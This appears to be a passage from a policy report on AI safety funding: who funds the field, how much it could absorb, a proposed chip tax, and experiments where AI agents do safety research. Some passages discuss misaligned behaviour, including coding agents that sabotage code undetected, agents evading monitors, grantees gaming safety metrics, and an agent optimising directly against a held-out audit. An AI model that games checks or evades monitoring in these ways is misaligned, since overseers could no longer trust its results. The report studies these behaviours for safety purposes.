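| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Model safety, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
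| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Seven smaller funders | about $60m | about $80m | Research, training and some advocacy | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m (about $88m) | £60m (about $80m) | Model testing, research and running costs | DSIT |
| US and EU bodies | about $24m | not known | Standards, testing and regulation | Staff guesses by McAleese |
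| AI companies' own teams | not published | $45m–$300m | Pay of safety researchers, without compute | Rough calculation above |

Without the last two rows, the total rises from about $0.6 billion in 2025 to $1.9 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, so the field's budget could halve if the couple who fund that organization changed their minds.

Company money rarely reaches outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and charities set up in late 2023, had a little over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI has promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, in the form of AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).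 This may well prevent harm, but very little of it is research on making AI systems behave as intended.

### How many people do the work

McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025 and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many of their staff worked on safety. His 2022 estimates for the two groups were 300 and 100.

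Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. An academic noted that the method counts people at organisations known for safety, so it misses university researchers who do the same work without the label. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics. The list also counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The undercounting is probably the larger error. McAleese listed 50 technical staff at the UK institute, while DSIT reported more than 100 by the spring of 2026.

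Far fewer people decide which projects get the money. Several forum posts, including The Counterfactual's, say that 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grantmaking. That figure comes from a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving in March 2026 and who called it a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. It covers only people who investigate and recommend grants. The same person estimated 70 to 90 when including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. The bulletin's staff numbers add up to about 110 people, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving.

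The Counterfactual also repeats a claim that three investigators handled $140 million of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025. The amount is about right, since the chief executive's letter gives $157 million across more than 200 grants, but the letter doesn't include the number of investigators. If there were three, each handled about $52 million and approved more than one grant a week on average. The number of investigators may have changed during the year, because the organisation was hiring quickly.

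Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new recruit at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He writes that when the organisation hires one fewer person, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year. One reader doubted that grantmakers were so scarce, because the field has about 1,400 people and 50 grantmakers, or only 28 people per grantmaker, and many of those people work at companies that need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the job is finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, so the number of people already in the field is a poor measure of the work. This seems reasonable for new organisations, but it doesn't explain why established ones wait months for a renewal.

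### Safety spending beside capability spending

AI companies do not usually report spending on capability research separately, so any ratio of safety to capability spending is rough. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cite audited accounts showing that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If it spends the same amount in the fourth quarter, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. Adding that to OpenAI's 2025 costs gives about $63 billion, which includes the cost of serving customers but leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer.

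The two companies spend about $34 for every dollar of the table's $1.9 billion that donors and governments put into safety. The ratio rises to about 76 to 1 if only technical research is counted, assuming it makes up 45% of the total, as it did at Coefficient Giving in 2025. It falls to 20 to 1 if safety spending also includes $300 million for company teams and OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence, assuming all of it is spent in one year. If only a third of the companies' costs went on making models more capable, all three ratios would be a third as large. Accurate figures can therefore be used to argue either that safety is neglected or that it isn't, depending on which spending is counted.

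Adding $3.3 billion a year from a 1% chip tax to the $1.9 billion would lower the middle ratio from 34 to about 12. The ratio would soon rise again if the companies carry out their plans. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic alone has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute.

### Donations still to come

Much larger private sums may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In October 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and the pledge at $112 billion. But the pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients (Canelakes, 2026,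 *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year.

Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, and has announced no timetable for giving the money away. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion, both valued at $95 a share. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until the spring. Some of the stock will go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

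Nobody knows how much of the charitable money expected from Anthropic's IPO will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026) found in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities for global health, poverty and animal welfare were preparing for a share. If the founders gave $112 billion over 20 years and put 10% of it into safety, the field would receive $560 million a year. If they gave the same amount over ten years and put 30% into safety, it would receive $3.4 billion a year, about as much as a 1% chip tax would raise. Both the donations and the tax revenue would shrink in an AI slump.

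The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, shows how slowly such wealth can turn into grants. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and had announced $130 million by the summer. The $250 million in the table is the bulletin's guess at how much of the $1 billion is for AI safety. Another $50 million went to 163 community groups for work such as local journalism, the arts and help with housing or benefits, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

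### What public money would add

If even a modest part of the private money arrives, the case for a tax-funded programme has to rest on what governments can do that donors can't or won't, rather than on a shortage of money.

Independence is the most important of these. The OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic founders hold their wealth in the companies that safety researchers study. If researchers found that Anthropic's best model was deceiving its users, the company's share price might fall, which would reduce the value of the fund that had paid for the research. Even Coefficient Giving has a connection, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, though Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit from it. Some research organisations already want more varied funding. Muehlhauser gives this as one reason why groups that Coefficient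 Giving likes can still be short of money, since less is available from other funders.

A chip-tax fund would have a milder conflict of interest. Its income would depend on the whole industry's sales, so it would lose little if one developer got into trouble. However, officials might be slow to support researchers who argued for building fewer data centres. Public researchers also need the companies' cooperation. The UK institute has tested more than 30 advanced models under access agreements that it negotiated with the developers.

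Governments can also commit money for longer, at least in principle. The UK institute has a planned budget of £60 million a year up to 2029/30, whereas the Anthropic founders can withdraw their pledges at any time. But that budget is less than the institute got in 2025/26, inflation will reduce its value further, and DSIT describes its figures as a guide. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant to Epoch AI is nearly as long a commitment.

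Secure facilities are a clearer case for public money. A rich donor could pay for a guarded building but could not give researchers security clearances or access to classified intelligence about biological weapons. Tests of whether a model can help build such a weapon need both, and research on protecting models from foreign spies might too.

Finally, donors leave some work unfunded. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, and it closed an open call for applications so that its staff could spend more time creating new organisations. That may be the best use of a small staff, but it makes it harder for capable researchers whom the grantmakers don't know to get funding. A public agency could run open competitions, as research councils do in other fields, and pay for dull but necessary jobs such as repeating experiments and maintaining test software.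 The UK institute already gives away Inspect, its software for evaluating models.

The main objection is that public money would replace private money. Suppose that for every tax dollar spent on safety, donors and companies withdrew a share *d* of a dollar. Then

net increase = public spending × (1 − d)

If the tax raised $3.3 billion and displaced other funding equal to 30% of that (d = 0.3), safety spending would rise by $2.3 billion. At current funding levels, even if every donor and government in the table stopped giving, the field would lose $1.9 billion and still have $1.4 billion more than it does now. But if private giving grew to $5 billion a year, the tax could in theory displace as much money as it raised.

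Public funding for AI safety would probably displace some of Coefficient Giving's spending on it. Coefficient Giving tries to equalise what an extra dollar achieves in each of its fields, and its chief executive's letter says it should move money whenever one field offers more. If public money paid for the best remaining safety projects, Coefficient Giving would therefore move some of its own money to malaria or animal welfare. The public might not mind, since the money would still do good, but some of the tax revenue would in effect be funding those other causes.

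Coefficient Giving, however, expects a wave of new donors and has responded by giving more now, so that safety organisations will be large enough to use the money when it comes. It also says that its main constraint is staff time. A public agency with its own staff would relieve that shortage, unless it hired those staff from Coefficient Giving.

DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending attracts an average of £2 of private research spending. That figure covers all British research, where companies often build on public discoveries to make products. Safety research often leads to no product, and free results give companies less reason to do their own research. A developer that cuts its safety team is unlikely to give the savings to charity, and could well spend them on training a more powerful model. Displacing company spending would therefore do more harm than displacing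 donations, and it would be harder to detect, because most of the companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

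## Estimates of how much the field could absorb

Published guesses at how much money AI safety could use well range from under $1 billion to $50 billion a year. Nobody has measured the amount, and the guesses differ mainly because they assume the money would buy different things. The highest assumes that AI agents will do most of the research, so a budget can grow about as fast as computers can be rented, while the lowest assumes the field has to find and train its own staff.

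### Seven billion dollars of pay

A forum post from November 2025 gives the most detailed list of what to fund. Its author wanted to show that money could reduce AI risk on a large scale even if nobody started new organisations, and roughly estimated the cost of each item.

| Purchase | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers from AI companies | 50 people at $100 million a year | $5 billion a year |
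| More junior researchers | 200 people at $10 million a year | $2 billion a year |
| Compute for researchers outside AI companies | A rough guess | $100 million a year |
| Public awareness of AI risk | A guess at the useful maximum | $500 million a year |
| Masks, in case AI helps someone design a pathogen | Three $3 masks for each of 350 million Americans | About $3 billion, once |
| US residence permits for foreign safety researchers | 100 people at $1 million | $100 million, once |

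The yearly items add up to $7.6 billion and the one-off items to about $3.1 billion. Of the $7.1 billion a year that would go to research, $7 billion is pay for 250 people. At $400,000 each, the average in the 2023 forum post, those 250 people would cost $100 million, and $7 billion would employ 17,500. The total depends far more on how much each person is paid than on the amount of research.

If the number of first-rate AI researchers is fixed for the next few years, extra money will raise their pay without producing more of them, just as it raises the price of chips during a shortage. The money could still move some researchers from capability work to safety, which would strengthen safety research and take good people away from capability teams. But their current employers could match the offers, in which case the tax would only raise researchers' pay.

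The author calls the pay figure extremely optimistic. It is based on the offers that Meta made to rivals' staff, and Meta seems to have recruited few of the best. Many researchers are loyal to their companies, and the very best already have more money than they need. People who enjoy making models more powerful may also be worse at safety work. The author capped the number of juniors at 200, doubting that the field could supervise more.

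A cheaper version, matching the pay of senior researchers at AI companies, looks more promising. Most of them earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so matching the pay of 1,000 would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. No funder has tried this on such a scale, and some of the 1,000 would certainly refuse, but a programme that pays market salaries can at least stop hiring when good candidates run out.

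The $100 million for compute is harder to judge. Researchers outside the companies told the author that they did not feel very short of compute, while those inside said that they benefited a lot from having huge amounts. The author suspected that the outsiders lacked imagination. They may also have learned to choose questions that fit their budgets. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for training models, and a team used to that amount is unlikely to have a plan ready for spending $5 million. The $100 million would pay for 2,000 grants of $50,000.

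Some entries on the list have no upper limit on spending. The author thought that rewards for AI systems that report their own or another system's misbehaviour could absorb almost any amount. But people have run only a couple of small experiments on such rewards, and their capacity to absorb money is no evidence that they work. The author presents the whole list as a floor, for use when better opportunities have run out.

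### Paying AI agents to do the research

The $50 billion figure comes from a member of Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether AI models scheme against their users. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that very powerful AI may be close, and that funders should therefore aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two or three years. Hiring cannot grow fast enough to absorb that much money, but AI agents can absorb it if they are good enough at research, because anyone with the money can run more copies.

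The post does not explain where the range comes from, but it describes how a single project might grow to $100 million. A team proposes a pipeline, a largely automated process that turns compute into a safety result. The team and the funder agree in advance on what evidence would justify more money, and the grants then rise in steps.

| Stage | Grant | For running the pipeline | For staff and overheads | Evidence needed for more money |
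|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, one year | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | A graph showing that a measure of safety improves as spending rises |
| Expansion | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | For example, four more points on the graph with little or no flattening |
| Full scale | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | Good safety results that are still growing with spending |

A project that passed the last test could try for $1 billion. The team would have to publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and might also help an AI company adopt the method or join a company to install it.

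In an invented example, a team is building a program to detect sabotage by coding agents. With $300,000 of practice cases, the program detects 60% of the sabotage the team planted. With $1 million it detects 70%, and with $3 million, 79%. The funder pays for the next stage if the detection rate looks likely to keep rising. If the rate had stalled at 61%, the funder would have stopped and lost $5 million instead of $108 million.

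Even these grants need a lot of people. Nine full-scale grants would cost $972 million, about the bottom of the author's range. If one project in three passed each test, the funder would need 81 trials and 27 expansions to find nine projects that deserved full funding, at a total cost of $1.76 billion. The $2 million for staff in each trial would pay for about five people at $400,000 each, so 81 trials would employ around 400. McAleese counted only 600 technical safety researchers worldwide in 2025. Spending $50 billion on full-scale grants alone would take more than 460 grants and, at the same pass rate, over 4,000 trials. The top of the range makes sense only if a few dozen projects can each use $1 billion.

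The main objection is that teams would improve their scores on the measure without improving safety. For example, the post suggests counting the "egregiously misaligned" features that an interpretability pipeline finds inside a model. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some concept, and a pipeline could easily raise its count by splitting one feature into ten. A reader also pointed out that a well-behaved model has to recognise terrible behaviour to avoid it, so it would contain such features too. The count could then rise for years without anyone learning whether the model was dangerous.

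The Apollo author accepts that this may happen and says funders should then look for measures that are harder to game. If teams keep gaming every measure in some area, the funder learns to stop paying for that kind of work. This answer is reasonable only if the funder can tell when a team is gaming a measure, which a graph drawn by the grantee will not show. An independent group would have to keep a set of planted failures hidden from the team and test the pipeline on them before each increase. A $5 million test before a $108 million grant would add less than 5% to the cost.

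The reader who made the point about well-behaved models also thought that a $100 million project should noticeably reduce the total risk, since it would use a noticeable share of the field's money. One full-scale grant would be nearly 6% of this year's $1.9 billion from donors and governments. If a 1% chip tax added to that funding, the share would fall to about 2%, so a tax-funded programme could tolerate more failures. Another reader feared that every organisation would work alone on its own measure, and preferred open collaboration with universities and companies.

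The Apollo author argues that monitoring suits this kind of grant best because one set of agents can try to misbehave unnoticed while another tries to catch them, and each improves by competing with the other. Successes are also easy to count. Apollo is building a commercial monitoring product, so the author has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound regardless. Automated auditing, in which agents search a model for bad behaviour, could grow in a similar way if the agents can invent realistic and varied situations.

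Conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for a system far smarter than people to be safe, is much less suited to automation. The author found that models tended to give passable answers rather than good ones, and that nobody had a reliable way to grade their ideas. Progress here might also speed up capability research. Automation would be most valuable in conceptual research, but a funder would also find it hardest there to know whether $100 million had achieved anything.

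### How fast the field can grow

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario model that tries to separate the money available from the money the field could use responsibly. In its central case, donations linked to Anthropic and OpenAI raise annual funding from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, where it stays. The field can use only $0.92 billion in 2028. Its capacity catches up with annual funding in 2033, after about $20 billion has accumulated unspent, and by 2035 it could use $14.86 billion a year.

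Those figures imply that capacity grows by about 49% a year. That is ambitious but not absurd, because the field's headcount grew by about 40% a year between McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025, and each researcher can also use more compute.

The model's starting point is more doubtful. It puts the field's spending in 2025 at $0.22 billion, counting only safety in a strict sense. If technical research makes up 45% of what donors and governments are committing in 2026, it is already getting about $0.86 billion, nearly the model's estimate of what the field could use in 2028. Either the field can grow faster than the model allows or some of this year's grants will be wasted, and it is too early to know which.

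If the model is right, adding $3.3 billion a year from a 1% chip tax to $6.84 billion from donors would make $10.1 billion, which the field could not use in full until about 2034. Without the donations, it could use the whole tax by about 2032. The donations may well come. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, a forecast that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

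Grantmakers' experience has changed over time. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, wrote that a staff shortage had held the team back, but also that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it planned to spend about $40 million in five months of 2025 and had substantially more available if the proposals were good enough. Another of its grantmakers later reported that the team had tripled its staff in a year and tripled its grants, with about the same impact per dollar.

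If that is right, returns had not begun to fall at around $150 million a year. However, grantmakers were judging their own grants, most of which were too recent to have produced much. A tripling from a low base is also weak evidence of what the next tripling would achieve.

Readers of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argued about how much good work still lacks money. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The post's author declined to discuss particular groups, but replied that an organisation could use more money well and still be a worse choice than the funder's other options. They differed partly because Alexander was counting any grant that does more good than harm, while the funder, Coefficient Giving, was counting only grants that beat its current standard. A large public programme would have to accept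 a lower standard than that, but could still be worthwhile. However, the five groups would use only $50 million in total, or 1.5% of the revenue from a 1% tax.

Most of the rest would have to go to organisations that do not exist yet. Coefficient Giving says dozens of projects need founders, including a public scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology to check that countries are keeping to an AI agreement. Redwood Research, an existing AI safety organisation, runs on a $36 million grant, and it would take about 90 grants of that size to spend $3.3 billion.

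Some people who work with charities think worries about capacity are overdone. Fortune (2026) cites the novelist MacKenzie Scott, who has given away more than $26 billion since 2019 in large, unconditional gifts. The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed the results for three years, and 90% of recipients reported healthier finances, bigger programmes and less exhausted staff. This is good evidence that established charities can handle large gifts. But Scott could choose from a huge number of existing charities, while AI safety has perhaps a hundred organisations. The recipients were also describing their own condition, which doesn't show how much good the last million dollars did.

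### Spending that needs fewer grantmakers

One sceptical essay argues that research could not use billions and that most of the money should go into politics. Its author reasons that AI companies can ignore any technical advance unless the law makes them adopt it. Political spending would not require building a new field first, because film studios, advertising agencies and election campaigns already know how to spend large sums.

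The essay's figures do not add up to billions. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign cost $1.1 billion, but that was for the presidency. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, its main campaign fund had $125 million, and Meta was spending $65 million on state elections. Matching all three would cost $295 million. The November 2025 post capped public awareness spending at $500 million because it expected a campaign on the scale of Coca-Cola's $4 billion a year in advertising to backfire. The political gap has also narrowed. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the industry's main campaign fund had gone a full quarter without a new donation and safety groups had become major election funders.

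A government should not use tax money to campaign for its own policies, and American law restricts agencies from lobbying with public funds. The essay is more useful as advice to donors. If a chip tax paid for laboratories and test sites, donors could move their money to the political work that a public agency cannot do.

Another writer accepts that research needs the money but thinks grants are the wrong way to deliver it. A grantmaker has to study each applicant, so doubling the budget means roughly doubling the staff. A new recruit at Coefficient Giving might direct $30 million a year. At that rate, distributing $3.3 billion a year would take 110 grantmakers, and the world has only 30 to 60 who specialise in AI safety. Overworked grantmakers tend to back projects that other funders already back, or applicants with the most polished proposals.

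The suggested alternative is what the Center for Global Development calls pull funding, which pays only for a result that somebody has checked. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. With pull funding, the funder doesn't need to guess who will succeed, and people whom the grantmakers have never heard of can win. The writer proposes a prize of at least $100 million for one hard, clearly defined goal, and a steady supply of bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results, such as repeating a paper's main experiment or building a working test.

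A purchase commitment is a promise to help pay for a product that does not exist yet. Suppose AI companies would pay $300,000 a year for a good auditing tool, but a developer needs $1 million a year from each customer to recover its costs. The fund promises to add $700,000 a year for each of the first 20 customers, for five years, if the tool passes an agreed test. The fund pays up to $70 million if a tool passes and nothing if none does. Unlike a research grant, a purchase commitment also makes it likely that someone will use the result.

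Prizes and purchase commitments have had mixed results in other fields. In AI safety, the biggest difficulty is specifying the goal. A judge can check whether a mathematical proof is valid or whether an experiment can be replicated, but nobody can yet certify that a model has no hidden aims. A prize for that would reward the most convincing demonstration, which is the same weakness as a badly chosen measure in a staged grant.

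Pull funding also requires entrants to pay for the work upfront. A university team cannot borrow $20 million for compute on the chance of winning a prize, whereas an AI company can easily find the money. Bounties still need judges, and spending $1 billion a year on bounties of $500,000 would mean checking 2,000 winning entries plus all the losing ones. A tenth of a large budget could usefully go to prizes and commitments, but they cannot replace grants for work whose results nobody can specify in advance.

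### What limits each kind of work

Money helps most where researchers lack something they can buy. The table lists the main obstacles in each branch of safety research. The entry for monitoring and the need for realistic test cases in evaluation are based on the Apollo proposal, and the other entries are judgements.

| Branch | What limits it most | What money buys first |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Access to the strongest models, and ideas that still work as models improve | Compute for training open models |
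| Interpretability | Experienced people and ideas | Senior researchers who can supervise others |
| Evaluation | Model access, and secure buildings for weapons-related tests | Realistic test cases, and staff with security clearances |
| Monitoring | Compute, and records of how agents behave in real use | Millions of agent records, some with planted failures |
| Security | Secure buildings and well-paid specialists | A guarded test site, and teams hired to break into it |
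| Formal verification | People who can state exactly what software should do | Compute for AI agents that write proofs, and experts to check what they prove |
| Governance | People who know both the law and the technology | Long-term posts outside AI companies |

Model access is the only item that money may not buy, because a developer can refuse to let outsiders study its best unreleased model however large their grant is. A government could require developers by law to give access, which would cost the public very little and raise the value of everything else the government funded. Without access, much of the money for alignment training and evaluation would go to studying models that are a generation behind.

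A bigger budget also does not automatically relieve a shortage of ideas. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and grants in the field reward safe projects over ambitious ones. In the replies, a researcher who posts as Buck said that the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to explain a model's workings in full, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work. If Buck is right, a popular but mistaken programme can do harm even when money is plentiful, because it occupies scarce researchers. A public fund should therefore be wary of putting most of its interpretability money into a single approach, and should back several small teams with different ideas before it builds a large institute.

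### A plan at $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion a year

The plan below adds tax money to what donors and governments already spend. Most of its figures are illustrative, and the last column lists the sources for the others.

| Use | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers outside AI companies, at $500,000 each | $250 million (500 people) | $2 billion (4,000) | $5 billion (10,000) | Pay from the low end for senior company researchers; numbers illustrative |
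| Compute for those researchers | $100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion | First figure from the November 2025 post; others illustrative |
| Staged grants for automated research | $390 million | $3.9 billion | $50 billion | Grant sizes from the Apollo proposal; number of grants illustrative |
| Secure sites and model testing | $160 million | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | First figure is twice the UK institute's budget; others illustrative |
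| Bounties, prizes and purchase commitments | $50 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | Illustrative |
| Training new researchers | none | $300 million | $1 billion | Illustrative |
| Staff to choose projects and check results | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion | Illustrative |
| Left over | none | none | $18 billion | Remainder |

A 0.3% tax on Nvidia's $334 billion of yearly data-centre sales would raise **$1 billion**. The staged grants would pay for 18 trials, six expansions and two full-scale projects. The hardest part would be finding 500 more researchers, since the whole field had only about 1,100 people in September 2025. Hiring them would probably take two years and draw on universities and AI companies as well as training programmes. Coefficient Giving raised its AI commitments by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026, so an extra $1 billion from a new public agency looks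 feasible, provided the agency does not simply outbid existing organisations for their staff.

The first money should go to test sites, salaries for people who can supervise others, and small trials of automated research. Training gets nothing at this level because donors already fund it and its graduates need somewhere to work.

Spending **$10 billion** a year would require a tax of about 3% if sales and prices did not change. If the field kept growing by 40% a year, it would take until about 2030 to have 4,000 more people than in 2025. The agency would also give out more in one year than Coefficient Giving has in its history. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts that total at $7 billion for all causes since 2011.

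The largest item at this level is automated research, with 180 trials, 60 expansions and 20 full-scale projects. If AI agents are poor at it, most of the trials will fail their first test and up to $3 billion a year will have no good use. The other items could not easily absorb that money. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a ceiling of $10 billion, but unwise to promise the full amount in advance.

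Raising $100 billion would take a 30% tax if nothing else changed, or a 43% tax if sellers absorbed all of it. If buyers paid the tax and bought less, as ITIF assumes, no rate would raise more than about $73 billion. A budget of $100 billion would exceed the combined total annual spending of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about $63 billion.

Half of the $100 billion would go to 50 automated projects at $1 billion each, the top of the Apollo range, though nobody has yet shown that even one project can use $1 billion well. That $50 billion would buy 1.25 million chips at $40,000 each, before paying for buildings or electricity. Chip factories are already full, so the programme would take those chips from other users, and its main effect might be to slow AI companies down. One forum commenter hoped for a field of this size, with a million alignment researchers at a cost of more than $100 billion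 a year. Growing from 1,100 researchers to a million would take about 20 years at 40% annual growth.

The remaining $18 billion, nearly six times the cost of the masks, is unallocated because none of the published lists includes a good use for it.

A fund could start by spending $1 billion a year and raise that by up to 50% annually, releasing each increase only when independent tests showed that the previous one had produced results. At the full rate of growth, its spending would reach $10 billion a year in just under six years. If a 1% tax raised a steady $3.3 billion a year, the fund would spend $4.75 billion in its first three years and save about $5.2 billion.

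The fund might need those savings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects the field's main donors are also heavily invested in AI, so they might be unable to fill the gap. If receipts fell by 80% in the fourth year, the fund could still pay for that year's $3.4 billion programme and have about $2.4 billion left. Another of Chen's respondents thought money might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly, but researchers would still need salaries.

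## Experiments on turning compute into safety results

AI agents can already do some safety research better and more cheaply than people, at least on small problems where a computer can score the answer. The experiments that show this cost thousands of dollars. A safety budget of $10 billion a year would have to spend much of its money on research by AI agents. The value of that research would depend on how fast results grow as spending rises beyond the first few thousand dollars, and on how anyone checks them.

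### Agents compared with human researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a small version of a problem that people may soon face, which is how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor. A weak language model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if the labels had been correct. The score for a method is

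gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher picks the better of two chatbot answers 60% of the time, and the stronger model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the stronger model to 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model fees, or about $22 per agent-hour. Two people working eight-hour days for a week at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, so the agents got a much better result for about the same money. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent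 new methods while the people were tuning known ones.

The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another worked on maths and failed on code. The stronger model in the experiment had 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The agents achieved a near-perfect score in the laboratory, but when the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly.

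Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten known faults of language models, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods and try each one on a small open model. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on a single H200 chip. The team threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

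Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, where each result was the share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score that the method closed. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 20%, compared with 28% under an arithmetic mean, and a method that left one benchmark unimproved would score zero. This made it hard for agents to do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

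On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on one of the faults, had up to eight hours to write down an idea. On all seven faults they covered, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips.

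Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people got one attempt each, while the agents tried about 150 methods and learned from the scores. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of about three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. The agents also only partly fixed the faults. On sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

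The same team also had a weaker model train a stronger one, which is closer to how developers might use such agents in future. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's alignment score to 65% with only 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because the agent was directly optimising its results on the audit that produces this score, which the team had kept as a final test in the main experiments.

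It is less clear how much the agents need human guidance. Wen and colleagues found that agents made faster progress when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they all drifted towards a few popular methods. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role when agents created new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. These results are compatible if agents are now good at finding methods that raise a score but still worse than people at choosing what to score.

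The number of well-defined problems with trustworthy scores would limit how much money agents could use. A $100 million grant would pay for more than 5,500 experiments like the one on weak supervision, at $18,000 each, and the $3.3 billion from a 1% chip tax would pay for about 183,000. Safety researchers have far fewer suitable problems than that. Experiments on harder problems would cost more, because some faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many such runs to measure them. Chen and colleagues worry that this slow feedback could make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

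### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal proof has a more reliable score than any benchmark because it is either valid or not. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas such proofs have historically taken experts years.

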